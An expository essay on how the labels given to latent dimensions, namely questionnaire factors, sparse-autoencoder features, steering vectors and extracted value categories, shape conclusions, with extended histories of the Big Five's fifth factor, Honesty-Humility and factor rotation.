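# How the naming of latent dimensions shapes conclusions in interpretability and value research

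## Latent dimensions and the step of naming them

A latent dimension is a quantity that researchers infer from patterns in data because they can't observe it directly. Psychologists infer personality traits this way, from questionnaire answers that tend to rise and fall together. Researchers who study neural networks do something similar with the numbers inside a network. In both fields the calculation produces numbers, and a person or a language model then chooses a label, a word or short phrase, to describe what they represent. Later studies tend to repeat the label, and a reader who meets a factor called "Openness" or a feature called "deception" will naturally reason from the ordinary meanings of those words. Psychologists have long disputed whether the numbers support such reasoning, and language model researchers have more recently begun to dispute it too.

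The dispute concerns four kinds of latent dimension: factors from questionnaires, features from sparse autoencoders, steering vectors, and value categories extracted from text. They differ in what they are derived from and in when researchers name them.

### Factors from questionnaires

Factor analysis starts from a table of answers, with a row for each person and a column for each item (a question or statement). The method computes the correlation between every pair of items and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, the factors, that would account for those correlations. In the classical model, as Yong and Pearce (2013), in *A Beginner's Guide to Factor Analysis*, present it, each answer is a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder:

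xⱼ = aⱼ₁F₁ + aⱼ₂F₂ + … + aⱼₘFₘ + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is a person's answer to item j, the Fs are that person's scores on the m factors, and eⱼ is the part of the answer specific to the item, including error. The weights aⱼ₁ to aⱼₘ are called loadings. If the answers are standardized and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between the item and the factor, and its square is the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for. Yong and Pearce give an example of an item with loadings of 0.56, 0.43, 0.41 and 0.33 on four factors. The squares add up to 0.78, so the factors account for 78% of the item's variance and the remaining 22% is specific to the item.

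Factor analysis produces a table of loadings whose columns are numbered "Factor 1" and so on. The researcher reads the items with the largest loadings and names the factor after what they have in common. Yong and Pearce describe this step as more of an "art", with no rule except that the name should represent the items well, and they count it among the method's limitations. They also recommend checking the low loadings. If heartbeat and perspiration load highly on a factor and the researcher wants to call it "anxiety", lethargy should have a low loading on it. Even a careful researcher can end up with two good names. The University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Exploratory Factor Analysis* uses the example of the decathlon, where results in the 100 metres, the 400 metres and the long jump group together. The tutorial suggests "speed" or "acceleration" as the name, since the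 three events seem to need both.

Soda, Murata and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about how they named their factors in *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*. They analysed the answers of 1,163 people in Japan to 181 items from six questionnaires on psychiatric symptoms. For each specific factor, the first author proposed a label based on the items with loadings of at least 0.30, giving most weight to those with the highest loadings, and the last author reviewed it. They meant the labels only to make their results easier to present and did not want anyone to reuse them.

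Soda and colleagues nonetheless chose which solution to interpret by whether they could name its factors. They started with 17 factors and worked down to 12, because some factors in the larger solutions were uninterpretable, with too few strong items or items with unrelated meanings. They still reported explained variance, reliability and links with diagnoses for every solution from 3 to 17 factors, including those with factors they could not name. They also distinguished two kinds of test. The first averaged each factor's correlations with psychiatric diagnoses, so its result did not depend on the factors' names. The second did depend on the names, because it checked whether a factor was associated with the diagnosis its label suggests and with no other. "Melancholy" passed this test because it predicted mood disorders and none of the other diagnoses.

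### Six items, one factor, three names

The name chosen for a latent dimension can greatly affect a study's conclusions. Suppose a psychologist asks several hundred people how well six statements describe them, and the analysis returns a single factor.

| Statement | Loading |
|---|---|
| I wait for the green light even when the road is empty. | 0.72 |
| I file my tax return well before the deadline. | 0.70 |
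| I read a contract to the end before I sign it. | 0.65 |
| I keep my seat belt on for the whole flight. | 0.61 |
| I return borrowed things on the day I promised. | 0.60 |
| I follow a new recipe to the gram. | 0.54 |

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings, so the first two items should correlate at about 0.50. People two standard deviations above average on the factor should score, on average, 1.44 standard deviations above the mean on the green-light item.

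The psychologist might call the factor "Rule-Following", because the statements describe people who do what they are supposed to do. "Caution" would also fit, because each of the six habits prevents a possible problem, and so would "Self-Control", because each takes a little patience.

A warehouse worker with a high score on the factor receives written instructions to use a wobbly ladder. A reader who knows the factor as "Rule-Following" expects the worker to climb, while one who knows it as "Caution" expects a refusal. "Self-Control" suggests little about the ladder but, unlike the other two names, suggests that the worker would stick to a diet longer than most people. The loadings are identical in all three cases. None of the six statements describes a conflict between following a rule and avoiding danger, so the data have no bearing on whether the worker would climb, and the reader's prediction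 comes from the ordinary meaning of the name. The psychologist could add a statement that does describe such a conflict, such as "I follow instructions even when they look risky", and check whether it loads positively or negatively.

Two teams could also find this same factor and publish it under different names, and readers might then take it for two traits. Psychologists call this mistake the jangle fallacy. The jingle fallacy is the opposite mistake of assuming that two factors are the same trait because they share a name.

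### Features from sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, the activation. One might hope to read the list entry by entry, but a single entry often responds to several things that seem to have nothing to do with each other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

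x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with almost every f equal to zero

The activation is x, b is a constant offset, the ds are the directions in the dictionary, and each f measures how active one unit is on the token. Training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the size of the fs, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. An SAE feature is a unit together with its direction and the record of the texts on which it fires. The equation closely resembles the factor model. The main difference is that factor analysis reduces many items to a few factors, whereas an SAE usually has far more features than the activation has entries and uses only a handful at a time.

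In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variance of the originals.

Here too, the raw result for each input is a small set of vectors, and someone still has to work out which concepts they correspond to (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Templeton and colleagues did this by looking at the texts that activated a feature most strongly. For feature 31164353 of the largest SAE, nearly all of these mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so the team labelled the feature accordingly. The feature also activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, and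 the team acknowledged that its interpretations might slightly misdescribe what a feature does.

The researchers tested rival names for another feature. It fired on a misspelt variable in Python code, which would fit "typo", "Python error" or "typo in code". But it did not fire on typos in English prose, and it did fire on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. They chose "code error", but noted that they had not shown that the feature covers every kind of error. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers mostly have a language model do it.

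The word "feature" can make it unclear when a dimension is named, because papers define it differently. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a numerical value inside the network, which may or may not match a "concept", a description in natural language. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that already corresponds to a concept and helps cause its expression. A newly trained SAE therefore has millions of features under the first definition but only candidates under the second. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may use concepts that people have no word for, and a labeller who found one would presumably write down the nearest phrase.

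### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. They usually compute it from two sets of prompts, one with the desired quality and one without. In its simplest form, the vector v is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

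*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes a variant that uses two sets of prompts. Each prompt in the first set begins with an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, then asks for thoughts on a common saying such as "Money can't buy happiness". Prompts in the second set ask for the model's thoughts without that instruction. The researchers label the first set 1 and the second 0, fit a regression that predicts the label from the activation, and use the regression's weights, scaled to length one, as the vector.

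Researchers chose the name "afraid of marriage" for the vector before recording any activations, and they created the prompts based on that name.

### Values extracted from text

Value extraction starts with answers or conversations that a language model has produced. A reader, often another language model, notes the values each reply expresses in short phrases such as "honesty" or "respect for autonomy". Researchers then group the phrases, for instance by similar meaning or by how often they occur together, and name the groups. The output is a list of categories, often with a count or score for each.

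The reader chooses words at two points in this process. The first is when labeling individual replies, before any dimension exists, and these labels limit which groups can appear. If the reader writes "honesty" beside one reply in which the model admits an error and "humility" beside the next, the two replies may end up in different categories even though the model did the same thing in both. The second is when naming the resulting groups, which is much like naming a factor.

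### Which comes first, the dimension or the name

Researchers find factors and SAE features first and then name them. For steering vectors, they usually start with a word and look for a direction that matches it. Value categories don't fit either pattern neatly, since researchers find the groups before naming them, but the groups are made up of words.

Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks where a concept is an input from tasks where it is an output, and they use this distinction to explain some disappointing results for SAEs. In one evaluation they review, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The concept in these tasks was known in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to questions where the concept is unknown, such as which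 quality of a headline predicts clicks. They count a concept as unknown if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer, so it may still be something as familiar as surprise. Researchers therefore tend to describe this kind of discovery with an existing word, which keeps all its usual associations.

The order changes what can go wrong. With a factor or an SAE feature, the method has found a pattern in the data, but the name may not fit it. A steering vector's name fits the prompts by design, but the direction may miss part of the named quality or include something else. In the marriage example, only the first set of prompts tells the model to play a character, so the vector could include some role-playing as well as fear. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction can change how often a model refuses without being the model's only representation of refusal,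 or a complete one.

The two orders are different procedures, but they can produce similar vectors. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats them as alternative ways of selecting a set of directions in the same space, so researchers can check whether the directions people defined in advance lie within the set that an SAE found. Steering doesn't have to start from a name either. Templeton and colleagues forced their Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) extracts the main directions along which a model's answers to a single prompt vary in style, then has a language model label them. For an image model, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) lets an SAE find the concepts and then matches them to words from a large fixed vocabulary, so a concept gets a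 poor name if the vocabulary has no good word for it.

### Early warnings in AI research

AI researchers were warning each other about misleading names long before they began studying language models. In April 1976, Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" in the newsletter of a professional group for AI. In it he criticized what he called wishful mnemonics, which are names in a program that describe what the programmer would like it to do rather than what it does (Paine, 2009). He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and may mislead himself most of all (quoted in Mitchell, 2021). McDermott advised researchers to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether they could persuade anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

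Mitchell extended the complaint to the names of tests. Names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation" had encouraged headlines about machines outdoing people at understanding language, when the machines had only outscored people on one particular set of questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning, drawing on Mitchell.

McDermott's programmer had written the loop and could read its code, but nobody writes a factor or an SAE feature. Both start with the kind of name McDermott recommended, such as "Factor 1" or "31164353". People can do very little with 34 million serial numbers, so descriptive labels are hard to avoid. The second half of his advice still applies, which is to persuade someone that the label is true.

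Before Mitchell wrote, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) had described a similar habit in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which they called suggestive definitions. An author chooses a technical term that already has an everyday meaning, "sneaking in connotations without the need to argue for them". Their examples include "thought vectors", the "consciousness prior", and techniques named "curiosity" and "fear". They also note that fairness research had used terms from legal doctrine to name simple statistics, so policymakers could conclude that fairness was easy to build in. A steering vector called "honesty" is open to the same objection, since it is a difference between two averages.

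Lipton and Steinhardt thought such language could be a useful source of inspiration if properly qualified, so they did not want to ban it. They worried more about later papers, because once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, a later author will confuse readers by either keeping it or replacing it.

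## The lexical hypothesis and the dispute over the fifth personality factor

Factor analysis can only group the items a researcher gives it. In personality research, those items have often been single adjectives from a dictionary, so the factors that can appear, and the names that seem to fit them, depend on which adjectives the language has and which ones the researcher kept. The usual justification for starting from a dictionary is the lexical hypothesis. It postulates that the personality characteristics that matter to a group eventually become part of its language, and that the more important a characteristic is, the more likely the language is to have a single word for it.

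Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, also take it as a sign that an attribute is important if nearly every language has a word for it, or if one language has many near-synonyms for it. The number of words affects the factor analysis too. Synonyms correlate strongly, so an attribute with a dozen words tends to form its own factor. An attribute with a single word has few other items to correlate with, so the factors leave most of its variance unexplained.

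### From eighteen thousand words to a few hundred

In 1884 Francis Galton looked through a dictionary for words about character and estimated that it held a thousand, each with its own shade of meaning but some overlap with others. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged Webster's and listed 17,953. They sorted these into 4,504 words for stable traits, such as "sociable", 4,541 for temporary states, such as "scared", 5,226 for social evaluations, such as "insignificant", and 3,682 others, including words for physique and talent. Independent judges agreed on the category less than half the time, and Allport and Odbert published Odbert's own classification.

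Later researchers mostly started from the 4,504 trait words. *Big-Five Model* (Johnson, 2017) reconstructs how Raymond Cattell reduced this list in the 1940s. Cattell added 100 words for states and, with the help of a student of literature, sorted everything into about 160 groups of synonyms. He then added groups for technical terms, intelligence, special abilities and interests, for a total of 171. Acquaintances rated 100 adults on each group. Cattell's team calculated the correlations on adding machines and laid out the table on a gymnasium floor to look for large values. They treated groups that correlated above 0.83 as identical and combined those between 0.45 and 0.83, which left 67. Cattell cut these to about 35 over the following years, largely by considering their meanings.

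Two Air Force psychologists, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, found the same five factors in eight sets of ratings on Cattell's groups. Warren Norman confirmed them in 1963, using 20 of the groups. This evidence all rested on Cattell's judgment about which words to keep, and Norman suggested going back to the dictionary. By 1967 he had a new list of about 2,800 words for stable traits, which excluded purely evaluative words, physical and medical terms, temporary states and social roles. Lewis Goldberg cut the list to 1,710 by removing the rarest words and those that sounded least like dispositions. That was still too long for most studies. One widely used list has 435 adjectives, about one for every 40 words that Allport and Odbert collected.

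Saucier (2009) explains in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* that researchers made these exclusions because they worried that words such as "awful" and "outstanding" would produce factors that reflect how people respond to extreme praise and blame. But the exclusions changed the results. Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller kept evaluative terms and moods in a list of 400 words and found seven factors, two of which they called Positive Valence ("outstanding") and Negative Valence ("evil"). In Turkish, Goldberg and Oya Somer obtained the familiar five factors after they restricted their list to less pejorative words that more clearly described traits, but according to Saucier, their more inclusive list did not reproduce the five.

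Most lists also left out nouns and verbs. Saucier and Goldberg point out that these can describe people too, as in "he is a drunk" and "he's been drinking" as well as "he is drunk", and that some concepts may exist mainly or only as nouns or verbs. The adjective "drunk" usually describes a temporary state and the noun a habit, so a list that excludes temporary states and all nouns could miss the trait altogether. Studies of other word classes have found different dimensions. Dutch personality nouns produced a factor that researchers labelled "Malignity", which resembles Negative Valence, while Dutch verbs formed only two broad factors. One ranged from caring and cooperating to cursing and threatening, and the other from deciding and leading to fleeing and brooding.

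### Culture, Intellect or Openness

Four of the five factors have fairly settled names: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability (or its opposite, Neuroticism). Psychologists have argued about the fifth for decades and often write "Factor V" when they want to leave the question open.

Tupes, Christal and Norman called the fifth factor "Culture". Norman's four scales for it ran from artistically insensitive to artistically sensitive, from unreflective to intellectual, from crude to polished and from simple to imaginative. Johnson reports that Goldberg later explained this name as an artifact of Cattell's choice of words. Cattell had removed words about intellect in favour of an actual intelligence test, so the remaining words were largely about refinement and imagination. Goldberg's own lists included words such as "intelligent" and "analytical", and he renamed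 the factor "Intellect".

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa arrived at their name, "Openness to Experience", from questionnaires. In the 1970s they analysed the scales of Cattell's personality questionnaire and found a cluster that combined the scales for bright, tender-minded, imaginative and liberal thinking. They then built scales for six facets of openness. McCrae (1992) recounts in *Openness to Experience as a Basic Dimension of Personality* that they noticed the resemblance to Goldberg's fifth factor only in 1983.

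The table compares the items behind the main versions of the factor.

| Researchers | Source of the items | What defined the fifth factor | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman | Cattell's groups, after he removed words about intellect | artistically sensitive, intellectual, polished, imaginative | Culture |
| Goldberg | English adjectives, including ability words | intelligent, knowledgeable, analytical | Intellect |
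| German team | German adjectives, including ability words | ability, with weaker loadings for creative and imaginative | Intelligence |
| Dutch team | Dutch adjectives, excluding ability words | critical, mutinous and fierce, as opposed to meek and docile | Autonomy |
| Tellegen and Waller | Phrases from a sample of dictionary pages | conventional and old-fashioned, as opposed to curious, peculiar and progressive | Conventionality |
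| McCrae and Costa | Questionnaire scales from psychological theories | openness to fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas and values | Openness to Experience |

Comparing the Dutch and German results is especially informative because the two languages are closely related and the other four factors were very similar. The Dutch team told its judges to exclude words for "capacity, ability, intelligence, or skill", and McCrae (1994) thinks in *Openness to Experience* that this is probably why the Dutch fifth factor looks so little like Intellect.

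McCrae had argued in 1990 that English has few single words for several facets of Openness. It has "curious" and "inquisitive" for people who like ideas, but no common adjective for someone easily moved by music. Norman needed a phrase, "artistically sensitive", to include such a quality in his scales. If a facet has no words, it can't appear in a study of adjectives, and the factor will seem to consist only of the facets that have them. In his 1992 talk McCrae therefore accepted Intellect as a factor of English adjectives, but maintained that Openness was the underlying dimension of personality, which those adjectives represent imperfectly.

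*Psycho-lexically based Openness to Experience* tested this claim with 113 items from a trait list originally drawn from the dictionary. The vocabulary had at least some words for all six facets, so McCrae's claim is too strong if it means that the words are missing. But factor analysis of the items did not recover the six facets. This result is compatible with the weaker claim that the words exist but are too few or too loosely related to form separate groups.

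The two sides also disagreed about what a name is for. McCrae granted that "Intellect" describes what the adjectives have in common, but he thought psychologists should choose a name that leads people to expect the factor's actual correlates. High scorers are easier to hypnotize, seek more adventure and are more likely to believe in paranormal phenomena, which people would not expect from the word "Intellect".

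To support the broader name, he compared two short adjective scales for the factor. One used words he considered close to Intellect, such as "analytical" and "perceptive"; the other used words such as "original", "daring" and "liberal". The scales predicted ten outside measures, including education, creative thinking and artistic interests, about equally well. Among men, the average correlation was 0.34 for the first scale and 0.37 for the second. So researchers can measure the factor without obvious intellect words. But the comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the "Intellect" scale also contained "curious", "imaginative" and "creative", which fit Openness just as well. Several of the outside measures were also close to Openness.

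### How the name changed a finding about intelligence

Goldberg wrote in 1981 that words for the fifth factor tell people whether someone is "smart or dumb". If so, high scorers should do well on intelligence tests. McCrae reports that Goldberg's own Intellect scale correlated only 0.27 with a standard vocabulary test, so the two shared about 7% of their variance. McCrae and Costa had already collected answers to 80 adjective pairs, half of them Goldberg's, in *Updating Norman's "Adequate Taxonomy"* (1985). When they analysed the pairs together with eight cognitive tests, general intelligence formed a separate factor. McCrae concluded that "Intellect" was a misleading name and that intelligence was a sixth dimension.

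McCrae's own scale, however, has much the same relation to intelligence. In the 1992 talk, McCrae reported that total Openness correlated 0.29 with vocabulary and 0.33 with full-scale IQ in a sample of 67 people. The vocabulary correlation is almost the same as the 0.27 for Intellect. A correlation of this size looks like a failure for a scale called "Intellect", which readers expect to come close to measuring intelligence, but like good discriminant validity (evidence that a scale does not simply measure a neighbouring concept) for one called "Openness". A sample of 67 is too small to establish the Openness correlation precisely, but these data give no reason to think that Openness is further from intelligence than Intellect is.

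The name "Intellect" also affected which items experts chose. When Oliver John asked judges to pick adjectives for the fifth factor, at least 90% of them agreed on words including "logical" and "foresighted", but those two loaded on Conscientiousness. McCrae admits that the name "Openness" also causes confusion, because people take it to mean a willingness to talk about oneself. He found that a scale typified by the statement "I am a very open person" correlated strongly with warmth but not significantly with Openness.

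In *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "openness"?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) concluded that it is not, but they found a weak positive correlation between IQ and a facet of openness that they call "intellect". Its items include "I quickly understand things", so the facet partly measures how people rate their own intelligence. Whether this personality factor appears related to intelligence therefore depends on whether the items about quick understanding count as part of it.

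### Splitting the factor in two

In 2007 Colin DeYoung, Lena Quilty and Jordan Peterson proposed a compromise that keeps both names. They divided the factor into two related aspects, Openness and Intellect, and wrote a separate scale for each. If the division is real, the two scales should predict different things.

In *Are openness and intellect distinct aspects of openness to experience?*, Nusbaum and Silvia (2011) tested this on 188 students. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with four timed tasks, and creativity with three questionnaires about creative activities and achievements. They then estimated how strongly each aspect predicted intelligence and creativity with the other aspect held constant. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, so 0.62 means people one standard deviation higher on Openness should score 0.62 standard deviations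 higher on creativity.

| Aspect | Creativity | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Intellect | 0.07 | 0.46 |

The two aspects correlated at 0.36, so they overlap but are far from interchangeable. These results support the pair of names much better than the meanings of the adjectives alone, because each name led to a prediction that could have failed. The low figure for Intellect and creativity probably depends on what counted as creative, since at least one questionnaire emphasized the arts, writing and crafts. *Openness/Intellect*, a chapter on the creative personality, associates Openness mainly with artistic creativity and Intellect mainly with scientific creativity.

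Psychologists still disagree about what unites the traits within the broader factor. In *Openness to Experience*, Dubourg, Jach and colleagues (2026) keep that name for the factor but propose that its core consists of two mechanisms, curiosity and tolerance for ambiguity.

### Honesty-Humility and a different Agreeableness

The same early choices about vocabulary helped to hide another possible factor. Ten judges identified adjectives that are highly relevant to morality, and *On the Curious History of the Big Six* traced how English and German researchers had treated those adjectives up to 1993. The studies behind the five-factor model had left out some or all of the content about honesty and integrity, which made a factor for that content harder to find. Many moral words are also evaluative, so a rule that excludes evaluative words tends to remove them.

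The first signs of the missing factor came from languages outside the Germanic family. In a Hungarian study of 561 adjectives, Agreeableness split into one factor that was mostly about irritability and another that the researchers named "Integrity". Italian and French studies produced similar six-factor structures. In 2004 Michael Ashton and colleagues showed that the same six factors recurred across seven languages. The new factor is known as Honesty-Humility. Words such as "honest" and "sincere" define its high end, and "greedy", "conceited" and "hypocritical" its low end. The resulting model is called HEXACO, from Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness.

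These studies still excluded most evaluative words and moods, so Saucier examined eight others with wider lists, in Chinese, English, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish. None had reproduced the five-factor model. He found six recurring factors, and the six-factor model from the narrower lists matched their content better than the five-factor model did. Adding adjective scales for the six recurring factors also improved predictions of important outcomes over using the five factors alone.

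How well a factor carries over from one study to another is usually a matter of congruence. If a and b are the loadings of the same words on two factors, their congruence is

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

A congruence of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional. By a common guideline, values above 0.95 indicate the same factor and values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity. Saucier cites a comparison of 13 studies in which matching factors from six-factor solutions had an average congruence of 0.75, about the same as earlier comparisons had found for five-factor solutions. The six-factor model therefore replicates about as well as the five-factor model, but neither replicates very well by this guideline.

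Adding a factor also changed what "Agreeableness" means. In the five-factor model, Agreeableness includes humility, gentleness, warmth and generosity, while irritability usually counts against Emotional Stability. In the six-factor model, much of the humility moves to Honesty-Humility, and irritability becomes the low end of Agreeableness. High scorers on Agreeableness are now described as "peaceful", "tolerant" and "patient", and low scorers as "aggressive" and "hot-headed".

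Someone can be patient and slow to anger but also boastful and greedy. In the five-factor model, the boasting lowers this person's Agreeableness. In the six-factor model, the boasting counts mainly against Honesty-Humility, and the patience raises Agreeableness. A reader who combined studies of "Agreeableness" from both models would risk the jingle fallacy, since the two scales share a name but measure somewhat different things.

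### A language model in place of the raters

If personality factors reflect the vocabulary, researchers should be able to recover them from language without asking anyone to rate a person. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tried this with Microsoft's language model DeBERTa. They put each of 435 adjectives into the sentence "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] [adjective] personality". The model represents each blank as a list of 1,024 numbers that encode which words would fit there. Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists for each adjective, correlated the averages between adjectives, and extracted components, which are similar to factors. They then compared these components with those from 899 sets of human ratings on the same adjectives.

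The model's first three components resembled the human components for Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness, with congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Only the first reaches the guideline for fair similarity. All three exceed the 0.75 average between human studies in different languages, though that average was calculated somewhat differently. The model did not clearly recover Neuroticism or Openness. Its fourth component mixed the two, with "emotional" and "melancholic" alongside "philosophical" and "complex", and its fifth was the main component for only seven of the 435 words.

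"Intelligent", one of Goldberg's central words for the fifth factor, loaded at 0.77 on the first component, together with "kind", "sincere" and "generous", plausibly because all four are compliments. Saucier and Goldberg note that when researchers extract only one factor, it separates desirable from undesirable qualities.

Cutler and Condon had tried many models and sentences before settling on these, so they also reported how much the choices affected the results. The first three components also appeared with sets of 83, 1,710 and nearly 18,000 adjectives, and with seven of eight sentences. The choice of model mattered more. A model trained to detect toxic comments yielded only one matching dimension, and larger and newer models generally came closer to the human ratings. None of the 18 models recovered Neuroticism or Intellect as a separate component. Better models might do so, but the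 two factors are also less stable in human data. When Saucier combined eight American samples totaling 3,062 people, one-, two- and three-factor solutions replicated better than the five-factor solution.

### Objections and replies

A long-standing objection to personality ratings is that they may reflect the meanings of words more than the people being rated. In the 1970s Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that raters largely follow their ideas about which words belong together. Someone who calls a colleague "kind" will also call her "generous" because the words are close in meaning. The language model result strengthens this objection, since DeBERTa reproduced three factors without any ratings of people. A 1987 study by Dean Peabody also supports it. Four college students judged how similar trait words were in meaning, and their judgments alone yielded the five factors and a small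 sixth one for values.

Cutler and Condon reply that the lexical hypothesis predicts this agreement. If people coined words to describe real differences between each other, the structure of the words should match the structure of the differences. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but the match is not independent evidence that people differ along these lines, because raters who merely followed word meanings would produce it too. Better evidence comes from comparing the ratings with a different kind of measure. McCrae found that acquaintances' ratings on his adjective scales correlated between 0.21 and 0.30 with the rated person's score on tests of creative thinking. The raters could not have known from word meanings alone which of their acquaintances would do well.

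Another objection is that everyday words are a poor foundation for a science. Physicists don't derive their concepts from a dictionary, and Tellegen and Waller doubted that psychologists should. Saucier and Goldberg answer that the lexical approach only describes visible characteristics and does not claim to explain their causes. They compare its concepts to height, weight and age, everyday notions that a science of physical differences needs but must go beyond. They add that people, unlike atoms, talk about each other, and that personality consists largely of behaviour that people find worth talking about. This reply is convincing as long as researchers treat a factor's name as a description, but it doesn't support the claim that a person talks a lot because of their Extraversion.

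The best argument for the lexical approach may be that the alternatives are worse. Psychologists can write endless questionnaire items and cannot show that any selection is representative, whereas a dictionary is finite and compiled by someone else. But this advantage shrinks each time a researcher removes words by judgment, as the histories of Culture and Honesty-Humility illustrate. Cutler and Condon see language models as a partial remedy because a model can process all 18,000 words, which no human rater could do.

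McCrae's objection that some important traits have few words is the hardest to settle. Saucier and Goldberg respond that a trait with few words in any language is more likely to be the concern of a particular culture. They observe that intellect, imagination and unconventionality seem to matter more in modern individualistic societies, and that studies in different languages have found no common core for the fifth factor. McCrae regards Openness as a universal dimension of personality. Their response would refute him only if important traits always acquire words, and he rejects that postulate.

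## What the mathematics leaves for the namer to settle

Even with a complete and fair vocabulary, psychologists could not determine from the data alone which dimensions of personality to name. Many different sets of factors fit the same correlations, so a researcher has to choose one set before naming anything. A name such as "Extraversion" therefore depends partly on that choice.

### Rotating the factors

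Suppose people rate how well four adjectives describe them, and the analysis returns two uncorrelated factors. "Outgoing" loads only on the first factor and "moody" only on the second, while "impulsive" and "carefree" load on both. A researcher could draw each adjective as an arrow, with the factors as axes and the adjective's two loadings as coordinates. The researcher can then turn the axes to point in any direction.

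Turning the axes by an angle θ changes an item's loadings from (a₁, a₂) to

(a₁ cos θ + a₂ sin θ, a₂ cos θ − a₁ sin θ)

At 45 degrees, the sine and the cosine are both about 0.71, which gives the loadings on the right of the table.

| Adjective | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Moody | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
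| Impulsive | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Carefree | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0 | −0.81 |

With two uncorrelated factors, the model predicts the correlation between two items by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the two products. For "outgoing" and "impulsive", the original loadings give 0.80 × 0.57 + 0 × 0.57 = 0.46. The rotated loadings give 0.57 × 0.81 + (−0.57) × 0, which is also 0.46. The other five correlations also stay the same, and the two factors still account for about 65% of each item's variance, so the two solutions fit equally well. They would fit equally well even if more people were surveyed.

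A psychologist would probably call the original factors "Extraversion" and "Neuroticism", but the rotated ones "Impulsivity" and "Anxiety". Under the first pair of names, an impulsive person is both extraverted and neurotic. Under the second, impulsivity is basic, and an outgoing person is impulsive and not anxious.

Researchers usually prefer the rotation with the simplest loadings, where each item loads strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the others. Here the solutions are equally simple, because each has two items that load on a single factor and two that load on both. Which rotation is simplest also depends on which items the researcher included. Ten more adjectives like "impulsive" and "carefree" would favour the rotated factors, and ten more like "outgoing" and "moody" would favour the original ones.

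### Eysenck's axes and Gray's

The psychologist Hans Eysenck and his student Jeffrey Gray disagreed about nearly this rotation. Eysenck considered extraversion and neuroticism fundamental. He thought that introverts have a more easily aroused cortex than extraverts, and that neuroticism reflects activity in the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. Gray proposed in 1970 that the axes should instead follow two brain systems, one sensitive to signals of reward and the other to signals of punishment. He called the corresponding traits impulsivity and anxiety. He treated extraversion as the balance between the two sensitivities and neuroticism as their combined strength.

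Accounts differ on how far Gray turned the axes. *Personality and Conditioning* (Zinbarg and Revelle, 1989) gives 45 degrees, while *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality* (Pickering and Corr, 2008) gives about 30. *The Psychologist* describes Gray's anxiety as about two parts neuroticism to one part introversion, which works out at 27 degrees.

All four traits lie in the same plane, so Zinbarg and Revelle considered it impossible to choose between the theories on psychometric grounds. But the theories make different predictions about learning from cues for reward. Eysenck's theory predicts that introverts learn more readily than extraverts from these cues, and Gray's predicts the opposite. Both theories predict that introverts learn more readily from cues for punishment.

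Zinbarg and Revelle ran four experiments in which people had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. Performance was more strongly and consistently related to impulsivity and anxiety than to extraversion and neuroticism, which supports Gray's choice of axes. But the results contradicted both Gray's and Eysenck's predictions about extraversion. High anxiety also hindered learning more in impulsive people than in less impulsive ones, and in two experiments it helped the less impulsive. Gray had expected impulsivity and anxiety to work independently, so this is also a problem for his theory.

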